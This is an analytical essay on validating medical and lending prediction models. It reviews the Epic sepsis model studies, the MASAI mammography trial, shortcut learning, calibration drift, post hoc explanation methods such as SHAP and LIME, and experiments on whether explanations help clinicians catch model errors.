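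Better inputs can also change the accuracy gap. Erickson and colleagues tested methods on existing columns, and say that constructing new ones could change the ranking. Suppose that default depends on a borrower's monthly repayment as a share of the income left after rent. Boosted trees can learn this relationship from the loan amount, repayment period, income and rent, but an additive model limited to pairwise interactions cannot. If an analyst notices the omission, as Rudin's team noticed faults in the power-grid data, and adds the share as a column, the additive model can capture its effect with a single curve. The black box can use the new column too, so the gap narrows only if the interpretable model gains more from it.

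A model's small lead in accuracy over another can disappear at a new site, even when both are black boxes. *MamaDino* (2026) reports that its new network predicted cancer slightly better than Mirai across age groups on data similar to the network's training data. On patients from Oxford, both models had AUCs of about 0.66 to 0.69, and Mirai did better among women under 60.

Equipment may matter as much as the choice of model. *Validation of the Mirai model for predicting breast cancer risk* reports a C-index, a measure of ranking similar to AUC, of 0.63 for Mexican women scanned on one manufacturer's machines and 0.55 for those scanned on another's, although the intervals are wide and overlap. *TabArena* excludes data with distribution shift, so the small gaps it reports between models on credit data were measured under more stable conditions than most lenders face.

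### A comparison that could settle the matter

Researchers who introduce a model usually also run the comparison that evaluates it. Billa and colleagues warn that this can bias results towards the new method, and cite an argument that researchers often present exploratory comparisons as confirmatory. The remedy is to register the plan for the comparison before anyone sees the test data. Two teams would build the models, one interpretable and one unrestricted, with the same records, computing budget, working hours and access to doctors or loan officers. Each team should want its own kind of model to win, because the most common way to create or hide an accuracy gap is to put too little effort into one of the models.

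An independent group would reserve cases for testing from a later period than any the teams had used. The plan would set the decision threshold, the relative weight of each kind of error and the most accuracy the institution would give up for readability. The result would be the difference between the models' weighted errors, with an uncertainty interval. Rudin's first mandate would need a similar limit on lost accuracy.

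The test needs to be large. Suppose the two models make different decisions in 10% of cases, and one of them is right in 55% of those, so it makes one fewer wrong decision per hundred cases overall. By a standard calculation, researchers would need about 7,800 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Many public datasets are too small for this, but a large bank or hospital group has enough records to run the test before deploying either model. A bank would still know the outcomes only of the loans it had approved.

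## What external validation shows and how it fails

A fair comparison of two models shows which one makes fewer mistakes on an institution's recent cases. A hospital that buys a model built elsewhere also needs to know whether the published accuracy will hold for its own patients, and for how long. Vendors often answer that the model has been validated. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* warns that this term is ill defined and that people may wrongly take it as approval for clinical use. "Validated" can refer to at least five kinds of test, which detect different errors.

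### Five kinds of test

The table runs from the weakest test to the strongest.

| Test | What it can reveal | What it leaves hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out records from the same source | Overfitting to accidents of the training cases | Any flaw that all the records share |
| Records from a later period | Changes in patients, treatment or record-keeping | Dependence on local equipment and habits |
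| Records from another site | Dependence on the original hospital's patients, machines and habits | Flaws common to both sites; inputs that arrive too late in live use |
| Silent running on current patients | Late or missing inputs; accuracy before anyone acts on the output | How staff respond to the output |
| Randomized trial | Whether people fare better when staff have the model | Effects on rare groups and on outcomes nobody measured |

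A test reveals a flaw only if something relevant differs between the training data and the test data. For example, a test on held-out records would not have revealed the asthma error in the pneumonia project, and neither would a test at another hospital if doctors there treated asthma in the same way.

In silent running, the model scores current patients but staff don't see the scores. This catches problems that tests on stored records miss. For example, a database may list a blood test under the time when a nurse drew the blood, although the result reached the ward an hour later. A test on those records would let the model use the result an hour too early. Hiding the scores also keeps them from influencing patients' outcomes. If staff acted on alerts, they would prevent some of the predicted events, and some correct alerts would look like false alarms.

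Only a randomized trial shows whether patients do better, which is why London's conditions include prospective trials as well as tests on varied datasets. The other tests are still needed because good trial results at one site are weak evidence that a model will work at a hospital with different scanners.

Rare groups are a problem for all five tests. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, cite a rule of thumb that a validation study needs at least 100 to 200 cases in the smaller outcome category. To apply the same minimum to a subgroup, a hospital would need

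patients required = 100 / (subgroup's share of patients × rate of the outcome in the subgroup)

If a subgroup makes up 2% of patients and 5% of its members have the outcome, a study needs about 100,000 patients to include 100 subgroup members with the outcome. MetroHealth, a hospital in Cleveland, contributed 103,818 patient encounters to a recent test of a sepsis model, but only 30 of its sepsis cases were Asian patients. If a model caught 60% of those 30 cases, the margin of error would be about 18 percentage points, so the hospital could not tell whether the model finds three quarters of such patients or fewer than half.

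### The Epic sepsis model

The sepsis model tested at MetroHealth came from Epic, whose deterioration index did worse than a points score at Yale New Haven. Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and updates it several times an hour. Epic reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and reported an AUC of 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. With the alert set at 6 points, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, which gave it a sensitivity of 33%. About 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in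 time.

Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures comes from how each side defined sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. A model could do well on that definition by detecting signs that a doctor already suspected sepsis.

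*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this mattered by calculating the model's accuracy three times on 77,582 stays at the same hospital, each time discarding more of the later scores.

| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
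| Only scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before any sign that doctors suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The signs of suspicion were orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient formally met the criteria. The model did slightly worse than guessing when its predictions had to come before doctors suspected sepsis. Early scores also draw on less data, so the model's reliance on doctors' behaviour may not explain the whole fall. Whatever the reason, the low figure is the relevant one for a nurse who wants an early warning.

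Epic disputed the 2021 findings. *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* (Jercich) quotes the company as saying that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, that hospitals need to tune the model before using it, and that it would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. The choice of threshold doesn't affect the AUC, which covers all thresholds, and Kamran and colleagues note that the threshold used, 6, is within the range Epic recommended. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed even more cases. Epic's point about the 183 patients is stronger. Staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find each of them, which some hospitals might consider worthwhile for a condition as deadly as sepsis.

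After the 2024 study, an Epic spokesperson told Becker's that other organizations had published evidence of a positive effect on patients. A model with a poor AUC could still have such an effect if its alerts prompt a busy team to look at a patient again, but only trials could show whether it does.

In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the first version was a regression with the same coefficients everywhere, while the second is a set of boosted trees trained on each hospital's own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the second version on 227,091 encounters at four health systems.

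| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score at which the model catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

This time the outside test roughly confirmed the vendor's reported range of 0.83 to 0.86. Even so, if Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have missed well over 40% of its cases. Staff would also have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that develops within 12 hours.

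Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour when no blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who already met the criteria by then (last row of the table). If those patients count as missed, the model's sensitivity at Michigan falls from 60% to about 42%. Many of them probably arrived visibly ill and needed no prediction, but a buyer who reads only the AUC would not know they were excluded.

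The first version was a penalized logistic regression, which people can read, and the second is too complicated to follow. On the same patients, the first version had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84, and the second had a higher AUC at every site. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of complexity, because the second version was also trained locally and used a better definition of sepsis. But it does show that the first version's simple form didn't protect it against a badly chosen target.

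Reading the formula might have given that protection. Wong and Currey's team suggest that the first version performed poorly partly because it used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who saw antibiotic orders among the inputs could have asked whether the model was predicting sepsis or just picking up that her colleagues already suspected it. Epic told reporters that its customers had "complete transparency" into the model. If they did, hundreds of hospitals had the chance to notice the problem and adopted the model anyway. According to Epic, more than 100 organizations were still using the first version in August 2025.

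The spread from 0.65 to 0.84 also shows that the 2021 Michigan result could not establish how the model performed everywhere. All four sites used the same model and the same definition of sepsis, yet an honest test at one of them would have confirmed Epic's original claim. Michigan's result was still a good reason for Michigan to distrust the model and for other hospitals to run their own tests.

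None of these studies measured whether patients lived longer. They also tested predictions of the formal onset of sepsis, which a model can predict accurately even if it is the wrong target. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports that 153 clinicians who reviewed real cases would have started antibiotics an average of seven hours before that onset. The second version's median warning time ranged from about two hours at Emory to about ten in Oregon.

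### A randomized trial of AI in breast screening

The Swedish MASAI trial tested AI as part of the screening process, which is more useful than testing only how well a model ranks patients. It randomly assigned women in the national screening programme to standard reading, in which two radiologists examine each mammogram, or to reading with AI support. According to Lund University, the AI sorted the mammograms by risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read mammograms with a risk score of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. Radiologists still read every image, so the trial did not test the model on its own.

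*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) summarizes the trial's three reports. The first covered 80,033 women and found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 5.1 without, a difference that could still have been due to chance. Among all 105,934 women, the rates were 6.4 and 5.0, an increase of 29% (95% interval 9% to 51%). Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

Finding more cancers at screening does not necessarily benefit women, and it doesn't show how many cancers the radiologists missed. The final report, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), therefore counted interval cancers, those that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

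| | AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial tested whether AI support was appreciably worse than double reading, and found that it was not. The 12% reduction in interval cancers could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. Still, AI support saved radiologists a large amount of time with no sign of more missed cancers, which is a strong result and far better evidence than any AUC.

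The trial did not measure overdiagnosis (detecting tumours that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer. Both would be useful to know, because the table shows that AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2. If all the extra cancers would otherwise have surfaced within two years, interval cancers would have fallen by a similar amount. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably have surfaced later or not at all, although both estimates are uncertain. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. It can't distinguish these possibilities, because detecting a harmless tumour raises it too.

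*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* is more optimistic, and sees a real benefit because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Early treatment may well help many of these women, but a tumour that was never going to grow could look the same at diagnosis. Following both groups through later screening rounds would help to show how many of the additional cancers were of this kind. If AI support mainly finds cancers sooner, the number of diagnoses in the group screened without it should eventually catch up.

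The result also may not apply to other places or to newer software. A programme in which one radiologist reads each mammogram has no second reading to save. The trial used version 1.7 of Transpara, and version 2.1 already exists. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared the two on past mammograms. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older one. For interval cancers the versions were almost level, at 44.5% and 45.0%. This suggests the update did no harm, but nobody has randomized women to the new version, and repeating a trial of 100,000 women for every update would be impractical.

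### Shortcuts

A model takes a shortcut when it relies on a cue that occurs with the outcome in its training data but has nothing to do with the disease. In the best-known example, from Zech and colleagues, a chest X-ray model used the word "portable" that appeared on some of the images. Staff bring portable machines to patients too ill to go to the X-ray department, so the word is a sign of serious illness. *Epistemic Compression* (Lukas, 2026) lists the same word among the cues that misled models built to detect Covid-19.

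A model could appear to detect pneumonia by looking only for a word printed on portable X-rays, as these invented figures show. Suppose a hospital X-rays 1,000 patients, 300 of them with a portable machine. Pneumonia is present in 120 of those 300 and in 35 of the other 700. A model that only looks for the word would flag 77% of the patients with pneumonia and 21% of those without, for an AUC of 0.78. At a hospital that doesn't print the word, its AUC would be 0.5.

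Held-out records can't expose a model that relies on a printed word, because they contain the same word. A test at another hospital may expose it, but only if the word is absent there or means something else. Many hospitals use portable machines, so this shortcut could go undetected in several outside tests. When accuracy falls at a new site, the drop alone doesn't show whether the cause is a printed word, a different scanner or a different mix of patients.

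Inspection can identify the cause if somebody recognizes the cue. This is fairly easy with a short rule list or a points score, because the cue would have to be an input. Image networks are harder to inspect. A heat map that highlights a corner of the image might reveal a printed word, but it won't reveal a cue spread over the whole image, such as the texture that one brand of scanner produces.

A third approach is to remove the suspected cue and test again. Van Calster and colleagues describe a network that predicted hip fractures from X-rays with an AUC of 0.78 on held-out images. When researchers compared patients with and without fractures who were matched on age, sex, weight and similar traits, the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched the scanner, its manufacturer and the urgency of the order, it fell to 0.52. Nearly all the network's apparent performance had come from facts about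 the patients and the hospital's routine. The researchers showed this with data from the original hospitals, without needing to follow the network's calculations. Kamran and colleagues did something similar when they discarded the scores that came after a doctor's order.

Matched tests catch such faults better than outside testing or inspection alone, but someone has to suspect a cue before they can test for it. Reading a model is one of the best ways to find cues to test. An institution with a black box has to rely on a list of common cues, such as the machine, the ward, the time of day and the orders staff have already placed.

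### Why no validation is permanent

Van Calster and colleagues agree with Riley's team that no model is ever completely validated. They give three reasons: patients differ between places, people measure the same things in different ways, and both patients and measurements change over time. A single external validation shows only how a model performed in one place and period.

A model's performance can vary greatly from place to place. Researchers tested one model that predicts death from Covid-19 on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. Its average AUC was 0.77, but a new hospital could expect an AUC anywhere from 0.63 to 0.87, and between 0.23 and 1.89 times as many deaths as the model predicted. Even after 24 validations, a new hospital would know very little about how well the model would work on its own patients.

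Change over time often affects calibration more than ranking. EuroSCORE predicts whether a patient will die in hospital after heart surgery. In data on 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland, the death rate it predicted rose from 5.6% in 2001 to 7.6% by 2011, while the true rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. The model had come to overstate the risk almost threefold, but its AUC showed no steady decline, so a hospital that checked only the AUC would have missed the problem. Patients might have refused operations that they would very likely have survived.

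Simple models can fail this way too. In another study that Van Calster and colleagues cite, researchers used 2003 records to build several models of kidney injury in American veterans' hospitals, including logistic regression, random forests and neural networks. By 2012 all of them were overestimating the risk, though their AUCs had stayed near 0.75.

The practical response is recurring local validation, in which each hospital tests the model on its own patients before using it, keeps checking its performance and updates it when calibration slips. Wong and Currey's team also recommend local testing, after finding such large differences between four health systems. This is sound advice, but small hospitals will struggle to follow it. A hospital with ten sepsis cases a month would need 10 to 20 months to collect the 100 to 200 cases in the rule of thumb, and the model might drift in the meantime.

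Live use also distorts the local test. Staff at the four health systems were already receiving the new model's alerts. An alert may lead a doctor to order a blood culture and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the researchers' definition of sepsis. The model could therefore help create the diagnoses that make it look accurate. The researchers found no rise in the rate of sepsis, which is reassuring. They would have preferred to run both versions without showing staff the alerts, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

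Tests at other hospitals remain useful even if every hospital runs its own. Results from many sites show a buyer how much a model's performance varies, and a model with a narrow range is a safer purchase than one with a slightly higher average and a wide range. The local test then shows where in that range the model performs at the buyer's hospital.

### Do simple models last longer?

Lukas argues that they do wherever conditions change. The preprint proposes a Regime Index, a checklist that gives a decision problem up to one point for each of five weaknesses:

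- the relationships in the data change within a few years
- models fail to transfer between institutions
- there is little data relative to the complexity of the problem
- the recorded outcome is a poor stand-in or a matter of opinion
- nobody can specify the causes well enough to build them into a model

Lukas recommends simple models for problems that score three or more and accepts complex ones at one or below.

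The first test used 1.35 million loans from LendingClub, an online lender. Lukas trained models on loans from 2011 and 2012 and applied them unchanged to loans from 2015 and 2016. A neural network's AUC fell from 0.720 to about 0.68. The AUC of a logistic regression with eight inputs rose by 0.020, and Lukas's figures imply that it reached at least 0.69. A lender that chose between the two by their performance on the older loans would have picked the network, which did slightly worse on the later ones.

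The second test, on 68,546 intensive care stays in the MIMIC-IV database, suggests the opposite. A neural network's AUC for predicting death fell from 0.954 on the training period to 0.760 on patients from 2017 to 2019, while a logistic regression's went from 0.733 to 0.739. Lukas judges the logistic regression better because it was more stable. But the network still ranked the later patients more accurately, and stability doesn't help a hospital if the model is consistently less accurate. Most of the network's drop may also be due to overfitting rather than changing conditions, since an AUC near 0.95 on training data is a common sign of overfitting.

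Lukas then compares the index with published results in 15 fields and finds that it picked the better kind of model in 13 of them. The preprint describes this synthesis as exploratory and "hypothesis-generating, not a formal meta-analysis". Even that description may overstate the strength of the evidence. Five of the 15 fields are stable problems, such as board games and protein folding, where few people would expect a simple model to win. Of the eight wins for simple models, one is the intensive care result and another is a tie between COMPAS and a two-variable rule. In a third, Lukas counts the first Epic sepsis model as the complex one, although it was a logistic regression. Without these three, simple models win five of the ten fields where the index favours them.

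Some evidence directly contradicts the index. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* compared sepsis tools across the departments of one hospital. Fixed-rule scores were less accurate in departments where their few inputs were less informative, while the accuracy of machine-learning models varied less. A model with many inputs can rely on the others when one is uninformative.

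The preprint's most useful proposal, which doesn't depend on the index, is that an institution should use a transparent model unless a complex one beats it by a set margin on data from changed conditions. Rudin's mandates don't specify that the comparison should use such data.

### What strong validation requires

*Risk of bias and applicability of prediction models* sets a demanding standard: independent testing on new patients as they arrive, a full report of calibration, and a demonstrated effect on patients' outcomes. The review covered seven models for patients with an infection that can follow kidney dialysis. None met the standard, because researchers had not tested any of them prospectively or measured their effect on care.

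For a high-stakes decision, an institution should also ask for the range of results across several sites, a list of the people excluded from the test, a test on matched cases for likely shortcuts, and the exact version tested. MASAI provides the evidence that is hardest to obtain, a randomized comparison, for one version in one country. The second Epic model has prospective results from four health systems but no evidence on outcomes.

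How long a validation remains reliable is still mostly guesswork. Lukas estimates that data on intensive care deaths stay useful for about three years and credit data for about two, but describes these figures as illustrative. A proper study would train an interpretable model and a black box on the same records, freeze both, and run them at several dozen hospitals or lenders for at least five years. Every six months, an independent group would measure calibration and errors weighted by severity, and record when each model exceeded a limit set at the start. Some sites, chosen at random, would hide the scores from decision-makers so that researchers could distinguish changes the models caused from other changes.

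## Whether explanations help people catch a model's errors

Nobody can validate a model for every kind of patient, so institutions also need people who notice its errors. Many institutions keep a black box and add post hoc explanations for this purpose. If a doctor can see why a model diagnosed pneumonia, she should be able to reject the diagnosis when the reason is bad. This works only if the explanation describes what the model did and the doctor recognizes a bad reason. Critics doubt that the explanations are accurate, and experiments suggest that people often miss bad reasons even when the screen shows them plainly.

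### How the common methods work

Suppose a lender's black box uses only two facts about an applicant and gives these risks of default:

| | No missed payment | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Low debt | 5% | 10% |
| High debt | 15% | 40% |

The lender refuses anyone whose risk is above 20%. An applicant with high debt and a missed payment has a risk of 40%, so the lender turns her down.

SHAP explains this with Shapley values, which split the gap between her risk and a baseline among the facts about her. The baseline is usually the average prediction, but this example uses the 5% risk of someone with neither problem to keep the arithmetic simple. The method adds the facts one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one adds. If debt comes first, it adds 10 points and the missed payment then adds 25. If the missed payment comes first, it adds 5 points and debt then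 adds 30. Debt therefore gets (10 + 30)/2 = 20 points and the missed payment gets (25 + 5)/2 = 15, which add up to the gap of 35. Paying off her debt would cut the applicant's risk from 40% to 10%, but she might conclude from the 20 points that it would fall only to 20%.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a simple model to altered copies of one case. Copies that resemble the applicant count for more, and the analyst chooses how much more. If all four combinations in the table count equally, the best linear model gives debt 20 points and the missed payment 15, and puts the applicant's risk at 35% instead of the black box's 40%. If the copy with neither problem counts for almost nothing, debt gets nearly 30 points and the missed payment nearly 25, although the black box and the applicant have not changed.

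A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the inputs that would have changed the decision. The applicant's risk would have been 10% with low debt or 15% with a clean payment record, so either change would have got her the loan. Anyone with access to the model can check this by running the altered case. But often several counterfactuals are true, and the lender chooses which one she sees.

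A saliency map colours the regions of an image that most influenced the output. It shows which pixels mattered but not how the network used them. In an example from Rudin, the maps explaining the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" for the same photograph looked essentially the same. A developer who shows maps only for correct labels would never reveal this similarity.

### The dispute over fidelity

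Rudin reasons that any explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because a perfect explanation would make the black box unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time. A judge who can't tell whether an explanation is correct can't trust it, and Rudin concludes that the judge can't trust the black box either.

The 10% of cases in which the explanation's output differs from the model's are easier to catch, because software can compare the two and warn the judge. An explanation that gives the same output as the model for the wrong reason is much harder to detect. Rudin's example is ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS. The reporters fitted a linear model to the scores, found that race had an effect after they accounted for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear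 and may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history.

A linear model can easily make this mistake. Suppose a score falls steeply between the ages of 18 and 25 and then levels off. A straight line for age will underestimate the scores of the youngest defendants. If black defendants in the data are younger on average, the linear model can reduce its error by giving race some weight, even though the score never used it. Rudin would call the result a summary of predictions, not an explanation. Her objection doesn't affect ProPublica's finding that COMPAS wrongly flagged black defendants more often, because counting errors doesn't require knowing how the score works.

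Her argument about perfect fidelity applies mainly to explanations of a whole model. Shapley values match a single prediction exactly without replacing the model, but this is weak evidence that they are accurate, because invented contributions could add up to the same total.

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) sets out the medical critics' case before answering it. In 2021 Babic and colleagues called post hoc explanations "fool's gold" that gives doctors only a substitute for understanding. On their view, the explanations are rationalizations that make doctors less likely to question the output. A 2018 experiment supports this worry: explanation methods produced reassuring results even for untrained models. Ghassemi and colleagues, also in 2021, added that explaining an output doesn't justify it. Even a perfect account of how a model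 reached a diagnosis doesn't show whether the diagnosis is right.

Hatherley and colleagues answer that human experts' explanations often don't match how they reached their judgements either, and that patients rely on them anyway. Scientists also make good use of idealized models that are literally false. In a 2021 experiment, explanations made people better at predicting how a model's output would change when its inputs changed, which is a kind of practical understanding. Hatherley and colleagues also recommend combining explanations with information about the developer's design choices, the training data and known weak points.

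Hatherley and colleagues themselves point out a limit to the comparison with human experts. Suppose a manager rejects a new computer system and blames the budget, when he really fears for his own position. The budget may be a good justification, but his staff would waste their time finding the money. An applicant could likewise waste time paying off a debt because an explanation exaggerated its importance. In *Data over dialogue* (2025), Hatherley and co-authors are more sceptical, warning that some explanations may be useless and others may make a medical system less useful.

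*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, by Jacob Selbæk and Hugo Hammer, offers a newer defence of explanations by measuring how well they predict a black box's output. The researchers add up the effects that an explanation assigns to the inputs, treat the total as a prediction, and compare it with the black box's output for new cases. On 13 real datasets, SHAP's effects reproduced about 80% of the variation in the black boxes' predictions and LIME's about 54%. Rescaling LIME's effects raised its figure to 76%, so much of its shortfall came from their scale.

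They also tested how well the rebuilt models predicted the true outcomes:

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Black box (average of four kinds) | 0.917 |
| Additive model fitted to the data | 0.900 |
| Rebuilt from SHAP | 0.895 |
| Linear model | 0.883 |
| Rebuilt from LIME | 0.845 |

Selbæk and Hammer conclude that an institution can keep the black box's extra accuracy and lose little of what an additive model would have shown. But the test adds up separate effects, so it can't show what happens when inputs act together, and they attribute the black box's remaining lead to such combinations. The explanation therefore leaves out the part of the black box that might justify using it. In the lending example, high debt and a missed payment are much worse together than apart. The Shapley values of 20 and 15 don't show this, but an additive model with a term for that pair would.

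The preprint also measures only the information in an explanation, not whether anyone can understand it. An explanation that spread its content over 40 inputs could score well and still be useless to a loan officer. Simpler quality scores can mislead buyers too. Two established measures, which score explanations higher when they concentrate on a few inputs, gave a deliberately damaged explanation a higher score than the intact one about two times in three.

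### A language model's written reasons

A language model can give fluent reasons for a recommendation. If it writes them after its answer, they are a post hoc explanation, even though the same model produced both. They can influence the answer if the model writes them first, because each new word depends on the text before it. Even then, they may leave out something that affected the answer or include something that didn't.

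An institution can test a model's written reasons much as it would test a counterfactual. Suppose a model recommends refusing a loan and cites the applicant's debts. The lender can remove the debts from the file and run the model again. If it still recommends refusal, the original recommendation did not depend on the debts alone. The lender can also change something the reasons didn't mention, such as the applicant's sex. If the recommendation changes, the reasons left out a factor that mattered. The lender needs to run each version several times because answers can vary between runs.

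Written reasons that fail such tests can still be useful, since they may point a doctor to a laboratory result that she can check herself. Her check then justifies the decision. The reasons should not count as a record of how the model decided, and their fluency is not evidence that they are accurate.

### Clinicians with explanations

An explanation can make people more accurate without helping them catch errors. For a yes-or-no decision,

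accuracy with the model = a × F + (1 − a) × O

where a is the share of cases the model gets right, F is the share of its correct advice that people follow, and O is the share of its wrong advice that they overrule. Suppose the model is right in 90% of cases, and people follow 95% of its correct advice and overrule 30% of its mistakes. They are right in 88.5% of cases. Now suppose an explanation makes them more trusting, so that they follow 98% of the correct advice but overrule only 15% of the mistakes. Their accuracy rises to 89.7%, although they catch half as many errors.

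A study that reports only overall accuracy can't show whether explanations help people catch a model's errors. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* couldn't show this either, because its participants saw only correct advice.

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested how wrong advice from a model affected 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. According to The Hospitalist, each read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. A randomly chosen 226 received the model's predictions with heat maps, and the other 231 received the predictions alone.

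University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that unaided clinicians were right about 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and 4.4 with them. The researchers also trained some models to be biased, including one that predicted pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and heat maps did not prevent this drop, even though they highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. Some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it, even though the heat map highlighted an area outside the lungs.

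This study is the best single source of evidence here against relying on saliency maps as a safeguard, because its participants were clinicians, they were randomly assigned, and the model's errors were visible in the maps. But it was an online survey, and the clinicians had only a few cases from which to learn what the maps meant.

Hatherley and colleagues rely on a more favourable study by Senoner and co-authors (2024), in which radiologists looked for lung lesions. Teams with saliency masks were 4.7 percentage points more accurate than teams with only the black box. The experts also became more likely to follow correct predictions and to overrule wrong ones. The results may differ because the tasks were different. A radiologist can see whether the highlighted spot contains a lesion, whereas a clinician in Jabbour's study had to work out that highlighted bone meant the model was using age.

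A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a saliency map. The gain from adding the map was too small to distinguish from chance. In another, 118 people were randomly assigned one of three kinds of explanation, and counterfactuals did better than LIME on understanding, trust and satisfaction. None of the participants was an expert, and higher trust is an improvement only if the model is trustworthy. An earlier experiment found that explanations containing no information about the recommendation produced similar levels of reported trust to real ones.

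Explanations can lead people to reconsider their answers. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* describes cases in which readers of radiology reports and the AI were both wrong at first, and the readers corrected themselves after seeing the explanation for the AI's wrong answer. Hatherley and colleagues cite one study in which explanations reduced overreliance on AI and another in which they sometimes increased it.

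### When people can read the model itself

Readable models, which Rudin prefers to approximate explanations, don't automatically help either. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 members of the public estimated apartment prices. In the first, 1,250 people estimated prices in New York. Some had no model, while the rest saw predictions from a linear model with two or eight inputs and its weights visible or hidden. The predictions were the same across these versions for nearly every apartment, so any difference in behaviour between them came from how the screen presented the model.

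People who saw the two-input model with its weights were the best at guessing its predictions. They were not significantly more likely to follow their model than people who saw the eight-input black box were to follow theirs, although on ordinary apartments everyone would have done better on average by copying the model.

Participants then saw an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its estimate was far too high. People who could see this weight in the model corrected the estimate less than people who couldn't. On a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the people who could see the weight also made worse estimates of the selling price, and people with no model did better than either group. A second experiment with 750 people and lower prices gave similar results.

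Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers had distracted people from the odd layout. In the third experiment, people made their own estimates before seeing the model, and those who saw a clear model corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, a note pointed out that certain apartments were unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared. The third experiment supports making people record their own judgement before they see the model's, an easy precaution that Hatherley and colleagues also recommend.

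The participants were lay people with no stake in the price, so the results may not apply to loan officers who use the same scorecard every day. The results are also consistent with the asthma case, where Caruana's colleagues found the rule by studying a model before anyone used it on patients and had time to ask whether each rule made medical sense. The participants in the experiments had to spot a fault while making one estimate after another. Readability therefore gives more reason to expect good inspection before deployment than good supervision afterwards.

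### Feedback and the value of an explanation

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It compared people working with AI against whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. On average, the combination did worse by 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' g; 95% interval 0.07 to 0.39), but it did better than people alone by 0.64. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference.

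People and AI together outperformed either alone when people were better than the AI at the task (effect size 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (0.54). In one experiment, people alone spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73% and the two together with 69%. In another of the same design, using bird photographs, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, explanations are least likely to help when users can't do the task well themselves, which is when institutions most want a model.

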